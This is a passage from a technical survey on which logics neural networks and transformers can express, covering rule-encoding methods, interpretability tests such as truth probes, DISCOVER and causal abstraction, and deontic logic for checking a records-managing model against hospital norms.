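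Barceló and colleagues proved that networks with a global sum can compute every formula of *two-variable logic with counting*, which allows only two variables but includes quantifiers such as "at least five". They left open whether the networks can compute any other first-order property. Hauke and Wałęga (2025), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, showed that the networks can. Their example is the property that a graph's links rank all its nodes in a strict order, which two variables cannot express. Their network used specially designed functions, but Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, needed only sums. They proved that $n$ nodes are in strict order exactly when there are $\binom n2$ links and $\binom n3$ two-step paths. For example, three people in a ranking have three links and one two-step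 path, while three people who outrank each other in a circle also have three links but three such paths. If no node may have more than a fixed number of links, the first-order properties that the networks can compute are exactly those of graded modal logic extended with counts over the whole graph.

Even with a global sum, these networks cannot check the supervision rule. Suppose Ana supervises Ben, who treats Carl, and Dora supervises Emil, who treats Fay. In one hospital, Ana may read Carl's record and Dora may read Fay's, as the rule requires. In another, the two permissions are swapped, which breaks the rule. In both hospitals, each supervisor is connected to one doctor and one patient, each doctor to one supervisor and one patient, and each patient to one supervisor and one doctor. If the starting vectors encode only these roles, Ana gets the same vector in both hospitals after any number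 of layers, so the network cannot distinguish the two hospitals.

Giving entities different starting vectors removes the obstacle. RESHUFFLE uses random ones, and other networks mark one entity and compute how every other entity relates to it. *Systematic Relational Reasoning with Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (Khalid and Schockaert, 2024) notes that ordinary graph networks are expressive enough for such inferences but still fail on chains longer than those in training. One reason is that they compose the relations in a chain from its start. For a father's father's brother's daughter's brother's mother, this may require an intermediate relation that never occurred in training, although grouping the relations differently would use only familiar ones. The paper's network composes relations from both ends. Each vector holds probabilities for the possible relationships to the marked entity,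 and the layers imitate a known algorithm that composes and intersects these possibilities. The network rivalled the best neurosymbolic methods on long chains with far fewer parameters.

### Transformers and the order of events

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a sequence of tokens. At each position, an *attention head* computes a weighted average of the vectors at the positions it can access, with weights that add up to 1. In the matching logics, variables stand for positions in the input, and a formula defines which inputs the network accepts. The input could be a list of events at the hospital, such as "read" and "log".

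In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that first-order logic can define everything a transformer computes if it also has a *majority quantifier*, which means "for at least half of all positions". The proof assumes that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and uses numbers whose number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length. They did not prove the converse, and they expect that transformers cannot compute many of the logic's formulas, so the result is useful mainly for showing what transformers cannot compute. For example, no such transformer can compute how many ways there are to assign $n$ people to $n$ jobs when each person can do only some of them.

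The precision has to grow because equal weights over $n$ positions are each $1/n$, which eventually rounds to zero. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, this happens at roughly 100 million tokens for a common 16-bit format and at about 2,000 for an 8-bit one.

Exact matches require more specific assumptions. Andy Yang, David Chiang and Dana Angluin proved that linear temporal logic is equivalent to transformers that use *hard attention*, in which each head puts all its weight on one position, and *masking*, which hides later positions. Linear temporal logic describes sequences with operators such as "at some earlier point" and "since". It can express the order of events but not whether the number of events is even.

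Suppose the hospital requires reads and logs to alternate, starting with a read and ending with a log. A hard-attention head can look at the previous event and flag any repetition, and a later layer can check for flags. But real transformers use soft attention, which spreads weight over many positions. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proved that transformers with soft attention, masking, fixed precision and no information about positions are equivalent to temporal logic with "at some earlier point" as its only temporal operator. This logic corresponds to finite-state machines that never return to a state they have left. Checking alternation requires switching repeatedly between "waiting for a read" and "waiting for a log", so no transformer of this kind can do it for inputs of every length.

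Their experiments agreed with the theory. They trained transformers on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. The best run reached 100% accuracy on each of the five tasks that the logic can express, but on alternating sequences, which it cannot express, the best of 15 runs reached 87.7%. An older type of recurrent network reached 100% on every task in its best run.

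With a small change to the arithmetic, transformers can check alternation. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that transformers that round everything except the sums inside attention are equivalent to C-RASP, a simple programming language whose programs count how many positions so far meet a condition and compare such counts. A C-RASP program can check alternation by testing that the number of reads minus the number of logs is always 0 or 1, and is 0 at the end. Rounding probably doesn't explain the failed runs, though, because Li and Cotterell used 32-bit numbers, which were precise enough to average over every position in their sequences. There may have been a counting solution that training didn't find.

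Limiting attention to nearby positions also changes which logic a transformer matches. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) proves exact matches between logics and fixed-precision transformers, both for those whose heads cover only the last few positions and for those that mix such heads with ordinary ones. A head that covers only the previous event can detect two reads in a row.

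An equivalence doesn't limit the size of the network or formula. To require 1,000 repetitions of a symbol, the logic of Li and Cotterell needs a formula nested 1,000 levels deep, and *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) notes that the standard translation turns this into a transformer with 1,000 layers. Conversely, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) gives a task in which the network looks up one of $2^m$ stored items. A single soft-attention head can do this with vectors of length $m+2$, while a C-RASP program needs on the order of $2^m/m$ counts.

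Blank tokens after the input can give a transformer capacity it otherwise lacks. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers with enough blank tokens are equivalent to first-order logic with majority votes over pairs of positions, assuming that attention splits its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. The construction uses one blank token for every way of assigning positions to the formula's variables. For a formula with three variables, like the supervision rule, and an input of 100 tokens, it therefore uses a million blank tokens, as many as it would take to list every instance of the rule.

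All the results in the table hold for inputs of any size, except the one for Hopfield networks. The number of layers is fixed for each network but can depend on the formula.

| Network | Logic | Result | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network | penalty logic | equivalence, for a fixed set of atoms | exact |
| Graph network, neighbours only | graded modal logic | equivalence for first-order properties | exact |
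| Graph network with a global sum | two-variable logic with counting | the networks can do more | exact |
| The same, with limited links per node | graded modal logic with global counts | equivalence for first-order properties | exact |
| Soft-attention transformer | first-order logic with majority | the networks lie within the logic | grows with log of length |
| Hard-attention transformer, masked | linear temporal logic | equivalence | fixed |
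| Soft-attention transformer, masked | temporal logic with only "earlier" | equivalence | fixed |
| The same, with unrounded attention sums | C-RASP | equivalence | fixed outside attention |
| Averaging transformer with blank tokens | first-order logic with paired majority | equivalence | grows with log of length |

Altabaa and colleagues tested seven such theories on 19 tasks and found that none predicted every outcome. For learning at a fixed length, C-RASP predicted the outcome correctly on 16 tasks and the theory based on masked hard attention on 15. The theory based on majority logic was correct on only 10, because it rules out so little. Trained transformers learned to take majority votes and could still do so on inputs eight times longer than those in training, although hard attention cannot compute a majority. They also learned to find the last occurrence of a symbol and report what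 followed it, which C-RASP cannot express. They failed to fit even the training data when the task was to tell whether a count was odd or even.

### Written intermediate steps

A language model that writes out its reasoning uses each token it writes as input for the next one, so the number of consecutive steps can grow with the problem while the number of layers stays the same. For example, to find out whether the number of reads is even, the model can write "odd" or "even" after each event. Each new word depends only on the previous word and the latest event, so no step requires counting.

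With unlimited steps, transformers can simulate any computer program. Altabaa and colleagues trace this result to 2019, and *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves it for the soft attention that real models use. Such a transformer could search through all first-order proofs and would eventually find one for any entailed statement. If the statement is not entailed, the search may never end, as Church and Turing's result implies. Written steps are also slow because the model must produce them one at a time, whereas it can process blank tokens all at once.

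### Putting chosen rules into a network

The oldest way to put the hospital's rules into a particular network is to set the weights by hand. Systems such as KBANN and CILP, from the 1990s, use one neuron for each atom and a hidden neuron for each propositional rule. For the rule that Ana may read Carl's record if she supervises Ben and Ben treats Carl, the hidden neuron receives 1 from each true condition and has a bias of −2. It switches on if the total is at least 0, which requires both conditions to be true, and then switches on the neuron for the conclusion. The network feeds its outputs back in as inputs until nothing changes, so it computes exactly what Horn rules entail.

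The guarantee no longer holds once training begins. If training lowers one of the two weights from 1 to 0.9, the total falls to −0.1 and the rule fails. A bias of −1.5 would tolerate this change but not every larger one. d'Avila Garcez and Odense note that the rules can disappear altogether as training continues.

Another approach adds the rules to the training loss. Suppose a network gives Ana a score of 0.9 for staff and 0.6 for visitor, which the rules make mutually exclusive. Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, evaluate rules with fuzzy connectives. With product connectives, the exclusion rule has the truth value $1-0.9\cdot0.6=0.46$, and training adjusts the network to raise this value. Semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, treats the scores as independent probabilities and adds up the probabilities of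 all situations that satisfy the rule. This also gives 0.46, and the loss is $-\ln 0.46\approx0.78$. The two methods differ when an atom occurs more than once. For example, semantic loss gives "Ana is staff or not staff" a probability of 1, but the product connectives give it a lower value. However, adding up all the situations can take exponentially long.

Neither method guarantees that the network will satisfy the rules after training. The loss balances the rules against fitting the data, and even a loss of zero shows only that the rules hold on the training inputs. The network can also lower the loss by satisfying a rule trivially. For example, a network that never classifies anyone as a nurse satisfies "every nurse is staff".

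Rules built into the output layer still hold after training. A network that picks the category with the highest softmax score never assigns two categories at once, whatever its weights. To enforce "every nurse is staff", the output layer can replace the staff score with the larger of the staff and nurse scores, so that anyone who passes the threshold for nurse also passes it for staff. To enforce all three of the hospital's class rules, the network can choose among 28 outputs, one for each permitted combination of the six classes. The guarantee holds for every input, but it covers only the final labels, not the computation that produces them. It also depends on the design being exact. d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that convolutional networks, whose layers should respond to an object in the same way wherever it appears in an image, usually do so only approximately.

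### Reasoning shortcuts

Even a guaranteed rule doesn't guarantee that the network's labels mean what they should. In a *reasoning shortcut*, the network satisfies the rules with unintended meanings. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues built a dataset called MNIST-Half for a 2024 paper on this problem. A network sees two handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and learns only from their sum. It has to classify each digit, and a fixed program then adds the two results, so the rule of addition always holds. The training data contain four sums:

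$$0+0=0,\qquad 0+1=1,\qquad 2+3=5,\qquad 2+4=6 .$$

The first two sums force the network to classify 0 and 1 correctly. The other two do not determine how it classifies 2, 3 and 4. If it classifies every 2 as $a$, it gets all the training sums right by classifying every 3 as $5-a$ and every 4 as $6-a$. The labels run from 0 to 4, so $a$ can be 2, 3 or 4.

| Image of 2 | Image of 3 | Image of 4 | Answer for 3 + 4 |
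|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All three have perfect training accuracy and always obey the rule of addition, but only the first assigns the intended value to each digit. Enforcing the rule more strictly would therefore not help, but more informative data would. Adding the sum $3+4=7$ to the training set gives $(5-a)+(6-a)=7$, so $a$ must be 2. Labelling a few images of the digit 2 directly would have the same effect.

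## Testing a trained network for logical structure

The internal vectors of a language model trained only on text are unlabeled, so a researcher who suspects that an activation encodes "every nurse is staff" must first find the encoding and then show that the model relies on it. The weakest test is to try to decode a property from the activations with a probe. A stronger test is to replace the activations with vectors computed from an explicit formula. Researchers can also edit one part of an activation and check whether the output changes to match, or test the formula on combinations that weren't used to fit it.

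### Reading truth with a probe

A truth probe is trained on a network's activations for sentences labelled true or false. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about truth in a form the probe can extract. But the network may not use that information, and a flexible enough probe may have performed the logical operations itself.

Negation is a good test because a linear probe cannot do that work. Suppose each activation were just the sum of a vector for the fact and a vector for "is" or "is not". Then

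$$(\text{Paris is in France})+(\text{Paris is not in Spain})=(\text{Paris is in Spain})+(\text{Paris is not in France}).$$

Both sentences on the left are true and both on the right are false. As with the bonus for night nurses, no linear score computed from the fact and the negation separately can accept the true sentences and reject the false ones. If a linear probe classifies all four kinds correctly, including in sentences it was not trained on, the network must have combined the fact with the negation.

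A linear probe's success with "and" and "or" is weaker evidence that the network encodes logical structure, because the probe can compute the logic itself. It can count the true parts of a two-part compound sentence and add 1 if the connective is "or". The total is at least 2 exactly when the compound is true.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on plain and negated statements and tested them on fourteen unseen datasets, which added conjunctions, disjunctions and facts from other domains. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy peaked at layer 16, two layers deeper than for simple statements. In Gemma-2-9B, the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe fluctuated from layer to layer, while that of a probe designed to allow for negation levelled off from layer 21. Whether a model appears to have a truth direction therefore depends on the layer and the probe.

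*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) used a harder split, training probes only on simple statements and testing them on conjunctions and disjunctions of those statements. But its bar for success was low, because a probe passed on a topic if its AUROC exceeded 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing achieves 0.5.

Even a perfect AUROC can mislead. Suppose a probe counts the true parts of a sentence but ignores the connective, and each part is true half the time. Its AUROC is 1 on conjunctions alone and on disjunctions alone. On an equal mixture of the two, its AUROC is still 0.875, although no single threshold classifies more than 75% of the sentences correctly. Compounds with exactly one true part are the informative cases, because the connective alone determines whether they are true.

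### Replacing activations with a formula

McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER, which tests a whole vector instead of one property. It starts from a guess about the fillers and roles in an input. Each filler $f_i$ and role $r_i$ gets a vector, and the method computes

$$E=W\Bigl(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Bigr)+b .$$

The sum is Smolensky's tensor product representation, and $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift it to fit the network's coordinates. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, and the filler and role vectors to bring $E$ as close as possible to the network's activation. The researchers then replace the activation with $E$ and run the rest of the network. The *approximation accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which the output is entirely correct.

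Success is far from automatic, because the formula is restrictive. If roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the vectors for lists of letters must satisfy

$$E(\text{QMZ})-E(\text{QS})+E(\text{VS})=E(\text{VMZ}),$$

and most functions from lists to vectors don't.

The choice of roles matters a great deal. The table shows five schemes that McCoy and colleagues tried on small recurrent networks trained to reverse lists of up to six letters.

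| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles | Fit to the reversing networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | second | 6 | poor |
| From the right | third from last | 6 | nearly as good as both ends |
| From both ends | second, and third from last | 21 | at least 99.98% in all ten networks |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 | worse than both ends |
| None | present | 1 | poor |

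Counting from the right suits a network that has to produce the last letter first. The neighbour scheme has by far the most parameters but still does worse than counting from both ends, so a good fit doesn't come just from having more parameters.

The same held for four architectures trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists. With roles counted from both ends, mean accuracy exceeded 0.99 for eleven of the twelve combinations of architecture and task. The exception, at 0.973, was a transformer that had to compress the whole list into one vector. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, so that their original order didn't matter, the scheme without positions also worked fairly well. The method can therefore detect when a network needs little structure.

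### What a full stop stores

Language models produce a vector for every token at every layer, so it is less obvious which to use for a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the full stop, the first position at which the model has processed all the words. They studied seven models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1.

For each model, the researchers trained a separate decoder to reproduce the preceding words from the full stop's vector. The decoders were always right for sentences like "The spy helped the poet", typically right more than 85% of the time for lists of three to five nouns, and more than 50% for complex sentences, where a single wrong word counted as failure. When the researchers replaced the vector with its DISCOVER reconstruction, accuracy stayed perfect for the simple sentences and close to its previous level for the lists.

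For complex sentences, roles based on a word's position counted from both ends of the sentence worked much better than grammatical roles such as "subject of the main clause". This held even when a new decoder had to output the sentence's grammatical structure. The vectors at the full stops seem to store mainly word order.

The decoder also did better on the reconstructed vectors than on the real ones it had learned from. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reproduced 96% of complex sentences from the reconstructed vectors and 71% from the real ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model implements a symbolic structure imperfectly. They think the decoder learns to rely on that structure but makes mistakes because the real vectors are noisy, while the formula produces vectors with the same structure and no noise. They see this as support for Smolensky's view that networks only approach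 symbol systems in the limit.

However, DISCOVER computes its vector from the correct sentence. If the model's activation has lost the seventh word, the reconstruction will still include it. The 96% therefore shows that the decoder can read this format, but not that the activations contain that much information. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a good reconstruction captures what the network encodes but may contain more.

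### GPT-OSS on six tasks

The decoder for full stops was an addition, so those results don't show that a language model itself uses the structure. To test whether one does, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, solve six kinds of problem: arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. They replaced the vectors for the whole variable part of the input, at all 25 layers, and had the model generate its answer from the replacements.

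A typical syllogism has the premises "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters". The model has to choose the first valid conclusion from a list of four, which here is "No gamblers are polite agents".

The best role scheme assumes that each token's vector encodes that token and all earlier ones, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective in the second premise". GPT-OSS did almost as well with the reconstructed vectors as with its own on every task. The largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

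GPT-OSS itself was only 76% accurate on syllogisms, compared with 94% on turning active sentences into passive ones and over 96% on the other tasks. A version that closely matches its accuracy on syllogisms therefore also gets about a quarter of them wrong, though not necessarily the same ones.

Each vector reconstructed by the formula is a sum with one term per word, and no term depends on two numbers in an arithmetic problem or on the nouns of both premises. The sum therefore contains the problem but has no term for its answer. GPT-OSS still answers correctly, so it can work out the answer from the stored problem as it writes. The real activations may also contain intermediate results, but the model can evidently answer without them. The experiment finds the premises stored as text but doesn't explain how the model gets from them to the conclusion.

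### Editing one part

If an activation is a sum, one can subtract one term and add another. McCoy and colleagues try to turn the list Q, M, Z into Q, M, U by subtracting the formula's vector for "Z in third place" from the real activation and adding the one for "U in third place". In GPT-OSS, they make the same kind of edit at every later token that should also encode the edited word. The edit succeeds if the model answers as if it had received the altered input.

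Mean accuracy on GPT-OSS was 0.903 across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each. The table lists some of the edits.

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, so that the answer becomes −34 | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers in an expression | 0.978 |
| Change which function a program calls | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one list in a program to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object of a sentence to the subject | 0.980 |
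| Move a prepositional phrase in the same way | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause in the same way | 0.958 |

Nearly all of these are above the mean, so the other kinds must do worse on average. The examples also come from arithmetic, code and grammar, so they are indirect evidence about logic.

Editing only the token in question usually changed a word but often failed to change a position. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in one place and spreads information about structure over many tokens.

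McCoy and colleagues tested whether these edits change a word's grammatical position or only its place in the sequence. They paired edits that move an adjective between the same two places, such as fifth and eighth, but between different grammatical positions. They then applied each edit to the sentence meant for the other. In eight such comparisons, edits succeeded at least 94% of the time on the sentences they were meant for. Swapped edits usually succeeded less than 10% of the time, but reached 61% with relative clauses. GPT-OSS therefore responds to grammatical structure here, although word order also has some effect.

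### Combinations withheld from the analysis

None of this rules out a network that has an unrelated vector for every combination of filler and role, because DISCOVER could memorize those vectors one by one. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this by building such a network with random vectors. DISCOVER approximated it very well on familiar combinations but failed completely on new ones.

The stricter test is to withhold combinations while fitting the formula. For example, DISCOVER might see C in every place except third and then have to predict the vector for a list with C in third place. If the network had no system for combining letters with places, the best strategy would be to put the familiar letters in their places and guess where the rest go. With $n$ withheld combinations in a list, this succeeds with probability

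$$\frac{1}{n!},$$

which is 1/2 for two combinations and 1/120 for five.

Nearly all the small networks and all seven language models clearly beat this baseline. With two combinations withheld, GPT-OSS scored 0.94 on syllogisms and 1.00 on code and the three language tasks, but 0.43 on arithmetic, which is below the baseline. These figures come from the examples used to tune the method. The tuning had a large effect for three language models, whose accuracy on five withheld combinations rose from 0.00 to between 0.86 and 0.90 with a penalty that discourages unneeded dimensions in the filler and role vectors.

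The researchers withheld combinations from the analysis but not from the network's training, which may have included all of them. The result therefore doesn't show that the network can handle combinations that are new to it. Earlier studies often found that networks cannot, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic vectors only for the combinations they were trained on.

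All these experiments were also limited to hand-chosen roles and short inputs that followed templates. The method cannot identify the exact binding operation, because every major vector symbolic architecture is a special case of the formula.

### Several methods from one formula

Zhang and McCoy show that the same formula accounts for several popular ways of analysing networks. A linear probe for the subject of a sentence, for instance, needs no training of its own. One can undo $W$, unbind the role and compare the result with every filler vector:

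$$W_{\text{probe}}=F\,(u_j^{\mathsf T}\otimes I)\,W^{+}.$$

Here $W^{+}$ approximately inverts $W$, $u_j$ is the unbinding vector for the role, $I$ is the identity matrix and the rows of $F$ are the filler vectors. Probes built this way largely matched trained ones. Both did poorly at some positions in two types of recurrent network, even though replacing the activations with the formula's values gave the right output 99.97% of the time on average. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing.

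A *sparse autoencoder* describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Zhang and McCoy built one with a feature for each pair, such as "actor as subject", and it accounted for 96% of the variance on average, slightly less than trained versions. *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Zhang and McCoy reproduced it by computing the difference between the runs from the formula instead of running the model twice. Across layers and positions in three language models, the effects of the two procedures correlated above 0.999.

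If a probe, a feature and a patch all pick up the same structure, "actor as subject", their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. All the language-model tests also used the same sentence pattern, "the … will … the …", sometimes followed by its passive version.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

DISCOVER allows only a narrow family of maps between symbols and activations. *Causal abstraction* is more general, because it can test any algorithm with named intermediate steps. The paper *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a safeguard against "just-so" stories about how models work. Researchers run the network on two inputs and translate the activations from both runs into new coordinates. They then copy the coordinates for one of the algorithm's variables from the second run into the first, translate back and let the network finish. The *interchange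 intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

The result depends on which translations the researcher allows. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a circuit compares two pairs of objects and stores whether the left pair matches and what the final answer is. Those two bits determine whether the right pair matches, so a reversible recoding can turn the circuit into one that stores a bit for each pair. But the recoding computes an "if and only if", which is one of the steps the researcher was hoping to find in the circuit.

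The proof in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that unrestricted recodings can match any algorithm to any network rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- No two inputs have the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network's neurons can be grouped in an order that matches the algorithm's steps.
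- The network solves the task.

In a single layer, each input has its own activation, so a recoding can assign it any coordinates, including one that holds the algorithm's variable. Swapping that coordinate creates points that no input produces. The recoding can then carry out the algorithm itself by sending each of these points back to an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

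The assumptions are fairly mild. The second almost surely holds for untrained transformers with exact arithmetic. The third could fail because of the rank bottleneck, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because alignment also worked for networks that couldn't do the task. When the task was to compare two pairs, flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks. The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialized language models. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that hadn't learned the task, though less accurately.

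Allowing only linear maps gave more sensible results. In a model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own performance improved, and was nearly perfect only after full training. But some networks, such as the recurrent networks that repeat sequences, do not encode variables linearly. A test that allows only linear maps may therefore miss real structure, while one that allows any map finds structure everywhere.

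One reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that it works on new data. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned maps failed. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that the question of which maps to allow should be considered together with generalization and prediction. This reply only partly answers the objection, because the maps in the main experiments did work on unseen sentences with familiar names. Researchers had a similar debate about how complex a probe may be, and never agreed. The paper recommends using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

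### Linear maps can mislead too

In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead. They describe maps that join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output.

For example, suppose a network has three coordinates, $k$, $g$ and $n$, and grants access when $k+3n>0$. For staff, $k$ and $g$ are both 1, for visitors both are −1, and $n$ is 0 for everyone. The network therefore grants access to staff and refuses visitors, and $g$ has no effect on the decision.

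We can test the combined direction $g+n$ by swapping its value between two people while keeping $k$ and $g-n$ fixed. If a visitor receives the value from a member of staff, $g+n$ becomes 1 while $g-n$ stays at −1, so $g=0$ and $n=1$. The total $k+3n$ is then 2, and the visitor gets access. The reverse swap gives −2, and the member of staff is refused. Swaps within a group change nothing. The network actually reads staff status from $k$, but every swap gives the result we would expect if it read staff status from $g+n$.

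Sutter and colleagues found such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more general than rotations. They conclude that high intervention accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where a network represents a variable.

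DISCOVER is less exposed to this problem because it learns to reproduce activations and never trains its edits to produce a desired output. In the example, a formula fitted to the activations would change $k$ and $g$ together and leave $n$ unchanged. That edit would work for the right reason, although it would also change a coordinate the network ignores.

### What to report before claiming that a model represents a rule

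Suppose a researcher wants to write that a language model represents "every nurse is staff". Readers can judge this only if they also know the following:

1. **The readout and the permitted maps.** The researcher should fix both in advance and state who chose the roles, at which layers, and how many numbers the analysis could adjust.
2. **The same test on an untrained copy of the model, and for a rule it shouldn't have.** "Everyone on the staff is a nurse" is a natural choice. If either does as well, the success probably comes from the map.
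3. **Results for people, jobs and wordings withheld from the analysis.** These need a baseline for guessing, such as $1/n!$.
4. **The effect of edits in both directions.** Making Dora a nurse should lead the model to treat her as staff, while making her staff should not lead it to treat her as a nurse. Without this, the evidence may show only that the model has stored the sentence.
5. **The effect of each component of an edit by itself.** In the access example, setting $g$ or $n$ to zero leaves every ordinary decision unchanged, which exposes the false feature.
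6. **How often the model draws the inference correctly when nobody interferes.** On syllogisms, a close match to GPT-OSS still means many wrong answers.

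## Checking a model's reasoning against norms

A language model can correctly represent "every nurse is staff" and still open a record it should not. To detect such a violation, a checker needs the relevant facts, the norm with its exceptions, and a procedure for deciding from these whether the norm was violated.

Suppose a language model manages the hospital's records and has opened Carl's at Ana's request. Anyone who reads a record must log the read, except in an emergency, and anyone who wrongly fails to do so must report the gap to the auditor. The checker must establish whether Ana read the record, whether she supervises Ben, whether Ben treats Carl, whether there was an emergency, and whether she logged the read. If the log is unavailable, the right verdict may be "undetermined", because failing to find an entry does not show that there is none. A truth probe could at best supply some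 of these facts. It might detect that the model takes "Ana logged the read" to be true, but not whether she had to log it.

### Obligation, permission and breach

*Deontic logic* is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In its standard form, $O A$ ("A is obligatory") is true if A holds in every ideal alternative to the present situation, meaning every alternative in which people do all that they should. The other two notions follow from this one:

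$$P A = \neg O\neg A \quad\text{(A is permitted)},\qquad F A = O\neg A \quad\text{(A is forbidden)}.$$

The logic assumes that at least one ideal alternative always exists, so whatever is obligatory is also permitted, and nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. A readout can express the claim that Ana ought to log the read according to the hospital's rules, because that claim is true or false, unlike the instruction "log every read".

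$O A$ can be true while A is false, which is what makes a breach possible. Duties that arise from a breach, such as the duty to report a gap, cause trouble for the standard logic. Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with an example about a man who ought to help his neighbours. The hospital's version has four sentences:

1. Ana ought to log the read.
2. It ought to be that, if she logs it, she doesn't report a gap.
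3. If she doesn't log it, she ought to report a gap.
4. She doesn't log it.

These sentences conflict, although they seem compatible. By sentence 1, Ana logs the read in every ideal alternative, so by sentence 2 she reports no gap in any of them. Reporting a gap is therefore forbidden, but by sentences 3 and 4 it is obligatory.

Moving the "ought" in sentence 3 to the front, as in sentence 2, removes the contradiction. But the new sentence, "it ought to be that, if she doesn't log it, she reports a gap", already follows from sentence 1. Ana logs the read in every ideal alternative, so the condition "she doesn't log it" is false in all of them, and a conditional with a false condition counts as true. For the same reason, it ought to be that, if she doesn't log it, she deletes Carl's record. We also can no longer conclude from sentence 4 that she ought to report a gap.

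The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups the proposed solutions by what they change, such as the "ought" operator, the conditional, or the treatment of actions and time. Adding times to the duties works well for Ana, who ought to log the read before midnight and, if she hasn't, report the gap afterwards. It helps less with duties like "do not hit an opponent" and "if you hit one, do it gently", because both concern the same moment.

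Norms like these are hard to encode geometrically. The reporting duty needs a region for people who read a record and did *not* log it, but the region outside a box is not itself a box. Exceptions are also a problem. Learning of an emergency must remove the duty to log, which rules out methods that intersect regions, because they never withdraw a conclusion. Norms can also conflict. If one norm requires Ana to disclose a record and another forbids it, the two contradict each other in the standard logic. Every statement would then follow in a strictly exact encoding, including that everybody has breached every norm.

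### Norms as inputs and outputs

*Input/output logic*, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, separates facts from duties. Each norm pairs a condition with a duty. The logic takes facts as input and gives duties as output, but a fact doesn't become an output merely because it was an input. The fact that Ana read a record doesn't make reading it her duty. A duty also doesn't automatically become an input. If every log entry must be signed, Ana's duty to log a read doesn't by itself trigger the duty to sign, because the entry may not exist yet.

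Neural networks also have separate inputs and outputs. Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues (2012), in *Learning and Reasoning about Norms using Neural-Symbolic Systems*, used this similarity to adapt CILP, the older method of setting weights by hand. Their version, N-CILP, leaves out the feedback connections that would turn duties into facts.

N-CILP handles exceptions by rewriting the norms before it sets the weights. When one norm takes priority over another, the weaker norm gets an extra condition. With $\sim$ for "not known to be the case", the logging norm becomes

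$$(\text{read}\land\sim\text{emergency},\; O\,\text{log}).$$

In a simplified network, the hidden neuron for this norm receives 1 from "read" and −1 from "emergency", and has a bias of −1. It switches on if the total is at least 0. The total is 0 for an ordinary read and −1 for a read in an emergency, so the duty applies only to the ordinary read.

The network has no neurons that represent permissions. An action counts as permitted unless the network outputs a prohibition against it, and a rule that grants a permission only adds an exception to a prohibition. The hospital's ban on reading records therefore becomes $(\sim\text{mayRead},\; O\,\neg\text{read})$, which means that reading is forbidden unless mayRead holds.

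N-CILP treats duties that arise from a breach in the same way. Once the input includes the fact that Ana hasn't logged the read, the duty to report replaces the duty to log in the output. This suits an agent deciding what to do next, which is the use Boella and colleagues had in mind. But a checker still needs the duty to log, so it would have to compute the duty without the outcome in the input, then compare it with what Ana did.

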